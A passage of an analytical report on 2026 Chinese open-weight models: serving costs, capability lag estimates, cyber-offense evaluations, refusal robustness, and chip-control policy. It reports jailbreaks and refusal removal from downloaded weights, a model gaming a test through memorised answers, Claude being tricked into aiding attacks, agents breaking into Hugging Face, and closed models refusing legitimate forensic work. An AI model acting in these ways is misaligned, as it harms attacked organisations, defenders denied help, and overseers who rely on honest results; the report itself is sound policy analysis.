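| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server of eight 80 GB chips |
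| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB (actual files) | Eight B300s, or 32 H100s in four servers |

Many organisations can afford to rent the chips. DeepSeek assumed a price of $2 an hour for each H800. At that price, a server with eight H800s costs $16 an hour, or about $11,700 a month, and four such servers for K3 would cost about $47,000. Newer chips cost more, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for a proper service. Yotta Labs (2026), another cloud company, says smaller clusters can work for evaluation, with shorter texts and fewer users.

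Paying per request is much cheaper for most customers. At the average of $0.57 per million input tokens calculated earlier for Moonshot's coding service, $47,000 would buy about 82 billion input tokens, excluding the charge for output. A company that uses less than that needs some other reason to run K3 itself, such as keeping its data private or modifying the model.

Smaller models are much easier to run, and some perform well. The distilled Qwen 32B in the table came close to R1, the model it was distilled from, in maths but was further behind in science. Compressing it to 4 bits could lower its scores a little. DeepSeek's comparison of V4 Flash with the much larger V3.2 suggests that hardware requirements for a given level of performance are also falling.

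A large model can even run on a computer without enough memory to hold it. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes running a DeepSeek model with about 750 billion weights on a laptop with 24 GB. The files take up about 360 GB, so most of the weights have to stay on the disk and be read when needed, which is slow. A model with V3's 37 billion active weights uses about 18 GB of weights per token at 4 bits. A laptop that reads 6 GB a second would take about three seconds per token, or nearly an hour for a 1,000-token answer, unless it kept the most frequently used experts in memory. That may be tolerable for one question but not for an agent that has to write and test thousands of lines of code.

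### Chinese models on American chips

Foreign companies do much of the work of serving Chinese models abroad. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) reports that at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. American companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks sell access to Chinese models running on Nvidia and other American chips. Nvidia also publishes tools that help customers deploy the models.

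China couldn't easily supply this computing power itself. Bresnick and his co-authors point out that the country's manufacturers can't make enough advanced chips for Chinese companies, let alone for customers overseas. Open weights get around this shortage because each foreign host uses its own chips. The American controls make it harder for Moonshot to serve K3 from China, but they don't stop an American cloud company from serving the same weights to the same customers.

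The November 2026 rule doesn't change this. It restricts Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, whereas a host like Together AI runs the model itself and charges users for its output. The authors see a contradiction in American policy, since exporting more American chips also gives Chinese models more places to run. Washington could restrict these hosts, but users could switch to hosts elsewhere.

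Some users could also avoid American hardware, since the serving recipe for Kimi K3 links to a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. But those chips are scarce even inside China, so few foreign customers are likely to get enough of them to run a model of K3's size.

### Who gained access

For people in the United States or Europe who only want answers from a capable model, Chinese open-weight models lowered the price of a service that American companies already sold. The same is true for most startups on OpenRouter, which could have used Claude or GPT. Some of them did before they switched.

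Organisations that can afford a server gained more, because they can run a strong model on their own data, retrain it, and keep using it whatever its developer decides. Meta had already offered this with Llama 3.1, but DeepSeek's V3 needs far less computation per token, so it is much cheaper to serve. Without the Chinese releases, these organisations would probably have chosen Mistral's models or OpenAI's gpt-oss.

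People in China gained the most from everyday use of the models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there. This may help explain why Chinese researchers choose Chinese open models much more often than researchers elsewhere do. Governments that worry about losing access to American services also gained, especially after Anthropic switched off its two best models in June 2026. A government needs chips as well as weights to be independent, but it can train a national model from Qwen for much less than starting from scratch would cost.

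People with one ordinary computer gained better small models, although Meta, Google and Mistral already offered free ones. For now, the largest models mostly need more hardware than that. But K3's weights fit on a two-terabyte drive, and anyone who keeps a copy can run it later, when suitable hardware is cheaper.

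## How close the released models come to the frontier

On most measures, the best Chinese open-weight models of 2026 trailed the best American models by four to seven months. The gap seems to have widened in the autumn. Even so, open models have taken over a simulated company network and written working attacks on a popular browser. Their built-in refusals do little to stop someone who has the weights. There is much less evidence about whether these models could help someone make biological weapons.

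### Measuring a lag

A backward-looking lag is the time since frontier models first performed as well as the trailing model does now. If the trailing model comes out on date D with a score of S, and a frontier model first scored at least S on date T, then

lag = D − T.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on current tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points, and the formula doesn't tell us when an open model will get to 60.

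The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the trailing models will take to reach today's frontier. Suppose the frontier is 8 points ahead and gains 16 points a year, while the trailing models gain 12. The backward-looking lag, the time since the frontier was at the trailing models' current level, is 8/16 of a year, or six months. The forward-looking lag is 8/12 of a year, or eight months. The forward-looking lag is longer whenever the frontier is improving faster than the trailing models.

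Even a backward-looking lag can be very imprecise. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, a score of 144.6. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released on 16 April, score higher, so the lag is seven and a half months. But the margin of error on V3.2's score runs from 141.0 to 147.2. At the top of that range, V3.2 would match Grok 4, released in July, and the lag would be under five months, while at the bottom it would be at least ten months. The lag also depends on which date is used for o3. OpenAI announced it in December 2024, and counting from then puts V3.2 more than 11 months behind.

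Estimates of Kimi K3's lag behind the US frontier vary widely with the method used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot launched it in July. On a preliminary ECI score, the lag was 4.4 months compared with the American model scoring just above K3 and 5.3 months compared with the one just below. Trend lines, which depend less on individual release dates, gave a lag of 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI.

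scaling01 also estimated a forward-looking lag. Anthropic gave selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, in April 2026. The trend for Chinese models as a group reached its estimated ECI score in March 2027, 11 months later. The steeper trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave just under nine months.

### Why the choice of test matters

The Artificial Analysis index makes K3 look stronger than it is because 58% of the index's weight came from agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese developers concentrate on. Moonshot's launch results have a similar slant. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but 24 of the 35 covered vision or agent work and hardly any covered advanced maths. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

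The ECI depends less on somebody's choice of weights. It uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

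p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Solving a task that few models can solve raises a model's estimated ability more than solving an easy one. Epoch's version uses whole tests instead of single tasks, and also estimates how sharply each test separates strong models from weak ones.

No method can get much information from a test that every model now passes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so models should not all be compared on one fixed set. On old tests, open models would appear to catch up simply because no model can score above 100%.

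### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Most of the careful estimates come from Epoch AI, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a general figure, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several findings, including one from a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The latest cyber estimate is in Lee and Barry (2026), *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Each of the two CAISI lags below is the time between the release of GLM-5.2 and that of the American model CAISI judged most similar.

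| Source and date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models up to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average since 2023, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 on average |
| AISI, December 2025 | Open and closed models, from other groups' data | 4 to 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 on average |
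| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

Epoch's seven-month and four-month figures are compatible because they cover different periods and different sets of models. The seven-month average goes back to 2023, when Chinese developers were presumably further behind, and it includes closed Chinese models. The four-month average covers only early 2026 and counts open models from any country. That four-month gap corresponds to 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

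### The gap in late 2026

American models seem to have pulled ahead in the autumn, but a change in how they were scored makes it unclear by how much. Tom's Hardware reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. That 18-point gap is twice the gap between the best closed and best open models in June. Between those dates, however, Artificial Analysis changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one of how often a model makes things up. Working out how far behind Chinese models are in time would also require the date when an American model first scored 47 under the new method.

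The gap also looks wider on the ECI. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which is higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. scaling01's trend for Moonshot reaches 161 in December 2026 and rises by 13.8 points a year. If that continued, Moonshot would reach 174 around December 2027, some 13 months after Fable 5.2. This extrapolation is rough, and scaling01 fitted the trend in July, before GLM-5.3 and K3.1 came out.

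Tom's Hardware projects that the lag could grow to nine months as American companies block distillation and chips get harder to rent. The same article describes Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in intelligence, but Lee and Barry measured only cyber capability.

### Do public tests flatter the models?

Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, or accidentally on the questions themselves, since these are all over the web. The model may then do better on the test than on unfamiliar work. To check for this, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and never published. In PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working program in a different programming language. The table shows percentage scores on PortBench and three public tests.

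| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025, school competition maths | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench, rewriting programs | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 is level with the American models in maths and science but far behind them on PortBench. Z.ai claimed that the model's coding ability was between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than Opus 4.6, an older model.

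But some of this pattern comes from the difficulty of the tests. Three models that all score above 97% must be less than three points apart. Comparing odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) partly corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-bench and 5 times on PortBench, so the public test does seem to overstate how close GLM-5.2 is to GPT-5.5. However, Opus 4.8's odds are 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. One private test isn't enough to determine how large the effect is, and American developers are also tempted to tune their models to public tests.

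Scores can also depend on small details such as the prompt. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the maths tests and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the difference between the models in the table.

Evidence of memorisation is more direct for GLM-5.3. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own account, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find such flaws. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a different test by the security company Irregular, in which memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the answer to an old flaw may not be able to find a new one, so memorisation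 probably explains some of the difference between Z.ai's result and the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch measured.

### What the models can do in cyberattacks

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in two ways. It first gave them 70 short tasks, such as analysing a compiled program or finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. A data analyst could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest need more than ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

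AISI also put the models in simulated company networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack by themselves. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time, so on this test V4-Pro trailed the frontier by more than the seven months in AISI's headline range.

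The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although more attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

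*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack in "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models that anyone can buy access to had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts.

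K3 did badly at the most dangerous part of exploit development, the process of turning a software flaw into a working attack. The institutes used ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. K3 got 32% of the available points, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, whereas those models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's overall cyber rating is uncertain because it rests on this one test.

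A month later, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits, which K3 could not do. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of tests by Anthropic's researchers. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference of 1.5 percentage points is well within what chance could produce. If the 410 attempts were ten tries at each flaw, the 50 successes could come from as few as five flaws.

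Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. A match in August therefore means a lag of four to five months on this test, counting to the release of the weights. The longer lag that Lee and Barry report comes from a wider set of cyber tests. Mythos Preview was also no longer the best model at exploit development. It had scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's testing, well below the 76% average of the leading models in the assessment of K3.

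Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so independent results carry more weight. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in this field. Irregular found that the model completed three of 13 attack scenarios.

Epoch's test was closer to real life. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before the corrected version reaches users. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could use these fixes to work out attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim would only have to click once. Memorisation is a less likely explanation here, unless somebody had already published attacks on the same flaws.

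The simulated networks are easier to attack than most companies' networks. "The Last Ones" has no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path built for the attacker to follow. The attacker also starts with access to the network. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks without human help. They did not test it against well-defended networks.

Governments have published few such tests. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The assessment of K3 came out a week after the model's release.

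### Refusals

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and the model refused most of them. It also resisted publicly known jailbreaks fairly well, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused to help in ten exploit-development tasks that stated no malicious purpose. Attackers have no reason to state one, so refusals of this kind mostly stop people who haven't thought about their wording.

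Other tests gave similar results. K3's safeguards didn't prevent any of the offensive work in the joint assessment. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but not consistently enough to impede the tests. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, and report that the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their normal protections.

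Some harmless uses depend on this willingness to help, because people who defend computer systems also need to write and test attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* notes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026.

### Why safeguards don't last in downloaded weights

The developer of a closed model can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns, ban users and correct weaknesses that it discovers later. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model is protected only by the refusals that its developer trained into the weights, and a person who can change the weights can also change the refusals.

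AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse for someone who has the weights. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities. According to a Bulgarian news report, *Нов китайски AI модел показва опасен потенциал за откриване на слабости*, Anthropic also said that other people's modified copies without safeguards appeared online days after the tests. Most users therefore don't need to know how to make the change.

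Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. That gave defenders some time before the release, which Z.ai can't undo.

CAISI and AISI did not test any copies with their refusals removed, so their refusal rates show only the minimum help a determined person could get from these models. The institutes measured the American models' full ability by switching off the developers' outer layers of protection, which the public can't do. The difference between what a criminal can get from K3 and from a protected American model is therefore smaller than the ability scores suggest, and for some attacks K3 may be more useful.

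### Biology

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. It answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, though fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. The test measured whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct, so a model could look dangerous even if its instructions were useless.

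There is reason to think some of the answers would be good. According to AISI's trends report, by December 2025 leading models outperformed experts with PhDs at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. If open models were four to eight months behind in biology too, they would have reached that level by August 2026. GLM-5.2's results in general science are consistent with this. It scored 74.5% on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79% to 83% for the American models.

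That reasoning depends on the lag being similar in every subject, but AISI warns that its cyber results can't be applied to other capabilities. Making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill, which olympiad problems don't test. AISI's July comparison and the joint assessment of K3 covered only cyber, and Moonshot's 35 launch tests included none on dangerous biology or chemistry. CAISI's result shows that GLM-5.2 will answer sensitive questions, but not that someone who followed its answers would succeed.

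## Whether open releases defeat the aim of limiting proliferation

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can limit who has the model or monitor how they use it. But having the weights doesn't enable people to train the next, stronger model, and open models usually gain a capability months after closed models do. Open releases therefore defeat only part of the proliferation rationale, the argument that chip controls make the world safer by limiting who can obtain dangerous AI capabilities or delaying when they do. Whether the controls have made proliferation worse also depends on what Chinese developers would have published with more chips.

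### What advocates want the controls to achieve

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, called the October 2022 chip controls the beginnings of a "de facto non-proliferation regime". Belfield was comparing them to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't comply with international safeguards. Under Belfield's proposed equivalent for AI, countries could import large numbers of advanced chips only if an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, certified that they regulated AI properly.

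Belfield also wanted regulators to test high-risk models and decide whether companies could deploy them. The United States has no such power over Chinese developers. It can refuse to license a chip, but it can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) likewise observes that the controls limit what China can build in hardware but not where its open models compete.

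In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry mainly about terrorist groups and small pariah states getting dangerous AI. They rely on deterrence to restrain great powers such as China, since each could sabotage a rival's AI project if it felt threatened. Against terrorists, they recommend tracking chips, protecting model weights from theft and leaks, and making AI services detect and refuse malicious requests. They hope China would cooperate, as it did with the United States on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A Chinese open release undermines this plan even if every chip is where it should be, because it publishes the weights the plan tries to protect.

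Anthropic's *2028* (2026) emphasizes keeping democracies ahead of the Chinese government more. The company, which competes with the Chinese developers, argued in May 2026 that tighter chip controls and an end to distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also objected that once a model's weights are public, "any state or non-state actor" can remove the safeguards and misuse it.

These proposals combine aims that a free download affects very differently.

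| Aim | What it depends on | Effect of a free download |
|---|---|---|
| Limit who can train dangerous models | Control over large numbers of chips | Small, although people can modify the model they download |
| Delay everyone else while defenders prepare | The time between a frontier model and an equally capable open one | Ends the delay for that level of capability |
| Monitor users | Weights that stay on the developer's computers | Defeats it for that model |

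### Who can train a dangerous model

Chips are easier to control than models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that authorities can detect large training runs by the buildings and electricity they need, deny chips to particular buyers, and measure how much computing power a buyer has. Chips are also easier to control because few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in AI chip production have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each controlled good with both civilian and nuclear uses has between 6 and 59.

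However, the number of organisations that can train a given model grows as training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide the consequences into two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everybody, including the richest developers, gets better performance for the same money. In their notation,

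performance = f(investment),

where the function f rises over time. Suppose that some dangerous capability appears once performance passes a certain level. The biggest spender gets there first, a medium-sized company follows, and eventually an individual can do it. By then the biggest spender has moved on to something better.

Published weights let people use a model without waiting until they can afford to train an equivalent. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, as Epoch AI estimates for initial training, and a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report. The cost of training an equally good model then falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. A group with a hundredth of that, about $56,000, would have to wait a little over three years to train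 an equivalent, even ignoring salaries and experiments, but it could download V3 on the day of its release. Pilz and colleagues call publishing the weights of advanced models an "immediate, irreversible diffusion" of their capabilities.

A group that downloads V3 still can't train V4 Pro, which took about three times as much compute. It can cheaply modify V3, for instance by removing its refusals or training it on a specialised task, and may make it more dangerous, but it can't advance the frontier, which takes tens of thousands of chips.

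Chips also limit how many copies of a model someone can run at once. This matters to a government that wants to search thousands of foreign networks for weaknesses at the same time. A criminal who wants to break into one company needs much less computing power and can rent a server by the hour. Chip controls therefore still restrict what a large military can do with a downloaded model, but they hardly restrict a small group. Hendrycks and colleagues maintain that controls on compute substantially limit what terrorists can do. This claim is much more plausible if the terrorists would have to train a model than if they only need to run one.

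Pilz and colleagues describe an exception to the rule that the biggest spenders stay ahead. If a task has a performance ceiling, better models eventually stop being more useful for it, and smaller developers catch up. Some attacks may have such a ceiling. An attacker whose target hasn't installed security updates for a year gains little from having the world's best model instead of one six months behind.

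Belfield's case for controlling chips depends on more compute continuing to produce better models. He says that his proposals would make much less sense if this stopped or if algorithms improved enough to replace compute. He also accepts that restricting chips encourages people to smuggle them, make their own and find ways to train with less. In 2024 he could reply that most assessments found little smuggling, but that is hard to defend now that Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Anthropic responds to the point about efficiency by arguing that finding better algorithms itself takes compute.

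### How much delay an open release leaves

A delay is useful if somebody prepares during it. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users a critical period. For cyberattacks, defenders can use the best models during this period to find and fix software flaws before attackers have similar models. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers, who had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks the flaws AI finds and passes them to the people who can fix them. The White House has not said how quickly those flaws get fixed.

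The time may be harder to use in other fields. Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, so that knowledge from a model isn't enough to make a pathogen. They warn that even a better model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays some actors more than others. A state agency might steal the weights, distil a hosted model or build its own, while an amateur can do none of these. In Commey's model, each actor obtains an adequate substitute after a random time, and an actor that still has none always has the same chance of getting one in the next month. If actors obtain substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for well-resourced attackers (an average wait of 12.6 months)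 and 0.70 for defenders scattered across many organisations (17.1 months). These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Now suppose that an equally capable open model comes out after a time L. The actor then waits for T or L, whichever is shorter. The chance that it still has no substitute at time t is e^(−λt), and adding this up until the release gives the average wait:

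average delay = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λL)) / λ.

Commey uses the same minimum to model how long people take to put a published model to work, but he doesn't calculate this average or apply it to chip controls. The formula and the table's results extend his model and are not his findings. The table uses IFP's two figures for the Chinese lag, 6.5 months as observed and 13 months without distillation. All the delays are in months.

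| Actor | Rate λ per year | Open model after 6.5 months | Open model after 13 months | No open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker with no other route | 0 | 6.5 | 13 | No end |
| Defender | 0.70 | 5.4 | 9.1 | 17.1 |
| Well-resourced attacker | 0.95 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 12.6 |

Doubling the lag delays an attacker with no other route to the capability by another 6.5 months, but delays a well-resourced attacker by only three more. A longer lag therefore mostly holds back attackers with the fewest resources, so it does more to keep AI from terrorists than from hostile governments.

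These numbers are rough for reasons beyond the guesswork in λ. Commey's rate of 0.95 already includes the chance that a foreign developer releases a substitute, so combining it with a separate open release counts that route twice. A rate of 0.5 for the other routes would give average delays of 5.7 and 10.0 months. The formula also assumes that people can use an open model the day it appears. If they need two months to find the hardware and set it up, L is two months longer.

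### Whether defenders finish in time

Commey also calculates the chance that defenders finish protecting themselves before an attacker gets the capability. He considers a developer that gives its model to selected defenders first and publishes it later. If the defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, they win the race with probability

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)L)).

The same formula can describe a case in which defenders use a closed American model while a Chinese developer works on an open equivalent, though this again extends Commey's work. The table compares defenders who take 4.8 months on average, his baseline, with defenders who take two years.

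| Defenders' average time | Attacker | Open model after 6.5 months | Open model after 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | No other route | 74% | 93% |
| 4.8 months | Well-resourced | 61% | 71% |
| 2 years | No other route | 24% | 42% |
| 2 years | Well-resourced | 19% | 27% |

A longer lag helps in every row, but slow defenders would gain far more from working faster. Against an attacker with no other route, doubling the lag raises slow defenders' chance from 24% to 42%, while working as fast as the other defenders would raise it to 74%. Slow defenders are common, since many organisations leave systems unpatched long after a fix is available.

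The formula applies only to defenders who have access to the closed model. A small hospital that can't get Mythos Preview benefits from a longer lag only indirectly, if its software suppliers have access and it installs their updates.

### Watching the users

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that had tricked Claude, by claiming to do defensive testing, into helping it attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Monitoring exposed the attack but didn't prevent it.

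If the group had run an open model on its own servers, no AI company would have seen its requests. The victims could still have noticed the attacks, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But many organisations don't have anyone watching for such attacks.

An attacker can use a model that nobody monitors, so even if American companies watch their own users closely, they will stop few attacks for which an open model would work equally well. Monitoring remains useful against the most advanced attacks, which require closed models. More attacks fall into this category when open models lag further behind closed ones, so chip controls indirectly support monitoring if they increase that lag.

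Chatham House recommends combining limits on training compute, restrictions on what people can ask hosted models, and identity checks for cloud customers, because evading all three is harder than evading one. Restrictions on questions don't apply to a model that somebody runs privately. Identity checks might still help with the largest open models, since most people would have to rent servers to run them.

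The checks would reveal little about what a customer does with the model. Ansari reports that cloud companies already record which chips their customers use and for how long, and that software can recognise AI training from such data with 95% accuracy when customers don't try to hide it. Misuse is much harder to recognise, because a customer who runs Kimi K3 to attack a bank may use the same number of chips for the same time as one who runs it to write accounting software. Customers can also divide their work between several cloud companies. Chips that measure their own use could give inspectors better information, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

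Commey argues that training open models to refuse dangerous requests is worthwhile even though experts can remove the refusals. He assumes that such safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, which may be too optimistic given how quickly copies of GLM-5.3 without safeguards appeared online. Some models barely need modifying to be misused. In a CAISI test cited by Anthropic, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models.

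### What openness gives defenders

Safeguards on hosted models also hinder people who defend computer systems. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, its staff first tried to use leading closed models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. The staff then finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept sensitive evidence, including details of stolen credentials, away from other companies.

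Commey describes the case in detail but draws limited conclusions from it. Hugging Face didn't name the models that refused or measure how much GLM-5.2 contributed. The case also doesn't show that defenders need public weights. A developer could give trusted organisations a private copy in advance, or let known emergency teams switch off some safeguards on a hosted model. These arrangements would help large organisations, but would probably exclude a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software.

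In Commey's model, open release can favour defence because it is more likely to give something new to a scattered defender than to a well-resourced attacker. A year after a closed model appears, the defender has a 50% chance of having found a substitute by another route, while the attacker has a 61% chance. However, an open release at that point is most likely to give something new to an opportunistic attacker, who had almost no chance of finding a substitute. The overall effect depends on how much harm opportunistic attackers do with the model and how many defenders use it.

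Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. The table shows how often each produced the best result.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Open release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Early access for defenders, then open release | 31.3% |
| Permanently closed | 18.3% |
| Open release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions Commey allowed, and they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. The closed policy was best in only 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the range, and in 32.3% when he widened it. Still, the results show that openness can be the better policy even for somebody who takes misuse seriously.

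A country can also keep an open model as a backup for its cyber defence in case it loses access to American models, though Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this backup is more politically exposed than people commonly assume. An American or European open model of the same quality would provide all these benefits too.

People can support both open weights and chip controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models on its own would move the danger to where governments find it harder to see and regulate. It also argues that export controls work reasonably well for physical goods, which officials can trace. It therefore recommends building safety features into chips and making companies that sell open models share legal responsibility for foreseeable harm.

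### Controls or none, open or closed

Critics and supporters of the controls often disagree about what would have happened without them. Critics who say the controls backfired imagine that Chinese companies with plenty of chips would have sold closed models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, while supporters imagine that the same companies would have published better models sooner. Both outcomes are possible, and the table shows what each implies.

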